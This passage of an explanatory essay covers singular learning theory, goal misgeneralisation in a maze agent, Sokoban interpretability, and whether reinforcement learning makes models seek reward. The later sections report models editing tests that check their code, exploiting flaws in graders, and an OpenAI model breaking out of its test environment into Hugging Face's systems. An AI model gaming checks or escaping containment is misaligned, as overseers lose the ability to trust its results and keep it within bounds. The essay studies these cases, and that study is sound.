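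This objection does not undermine the measurements. According to the post, quantities like the estimated λ do track interesting changes in learning, but they should be interpreted without assuming the limit. Elliott and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether the terms their formula omits are small enough to ignore. Their experiment is good evidence that this measure of complexity rises as regret falls. It is weaker evidence that the free energy causes the stages, because showing that would require testing whether the formula predicts when they occur.

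### One score, two rules

If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

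The reward does not distinguish between the two rules, so which one the agent learns depends on something else, such as a preference for simplicity. When two policies have equal regret, the free energy favours the one with the smaller λ, by a margin that grows with log n. If training is short, it can favour a simpler policy even when that policy has higher regret. If the main experiment had stopped in its second stage, the mouse would have learned to head for the corner, although going straight to the cheese earned more.

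A lookup table would make the same mistake. When the cheese is moved, the most similar stored screen has the mouse in the same place and the cheese in the corner, so the stored action leads to the corner. The behaviour therefore does not show whether the agent has learnt a goal. Interventions could help, as they did in Sokoban. If changing one internal representation of a destination redirected the mouse from every starting point, that would be strong evidence that the network does more than store an action for each screen.

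### Does reward become the goal?

In REINFORCE, reward multiplies the change to the weights, and the network need not receive it as an input. Some researchers, notably Alex Turner, conclude that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but that the agent does not necessarily come to seek it. Others reply that training selects for reward-seeking in a system that understands its situation. For example, if a model can edit the tests that check its code, a model that seeks reward will edit them, while one that aims only for working code will not. The reward-seeking model will score higher, so training will favour it. This argument holds only if the model tries such edits during training. Otherwise the two motives earn the same reward, just as seeking the corner and seeking the cheese do.

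The Sokoban network supports Turner's view, at least for a small agent. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations that select a route do not represent its length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route joins up first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A separate output that predicts the return probably counts the squares on the route. The step penalty therefore shaped how the network chooses routes, but the network does not compare their penalties when choosing.

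Unlike a Sokoban network, which has no information about its own training, a language model may have a good deal. Comments on the post on singular learning theory quote Daniel Kokotajlo, who once doubted that AI systems would seek reward. He moved towards the opposite view after models exploited flaws in their grading while apparently aware of their situation. Another comment accepts Turner's conceptual point but argues that he was wrong in practice, partly because he wrote before training on checkable rewards became common.

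The same page discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for help with its task. Wanting to finish the task would explain this just as well as wanting the reward. Deliberately exploiting a grader is better evidence of reward-seeking, because finishing the task and getting the reward then require different actions, but training may only have strengthened a habit of exploiting graders. A more decisive test would offer the model a way to get reward unlike any that training had reinforced, which it should use if it seeks reward but not if it is acting only from habit.
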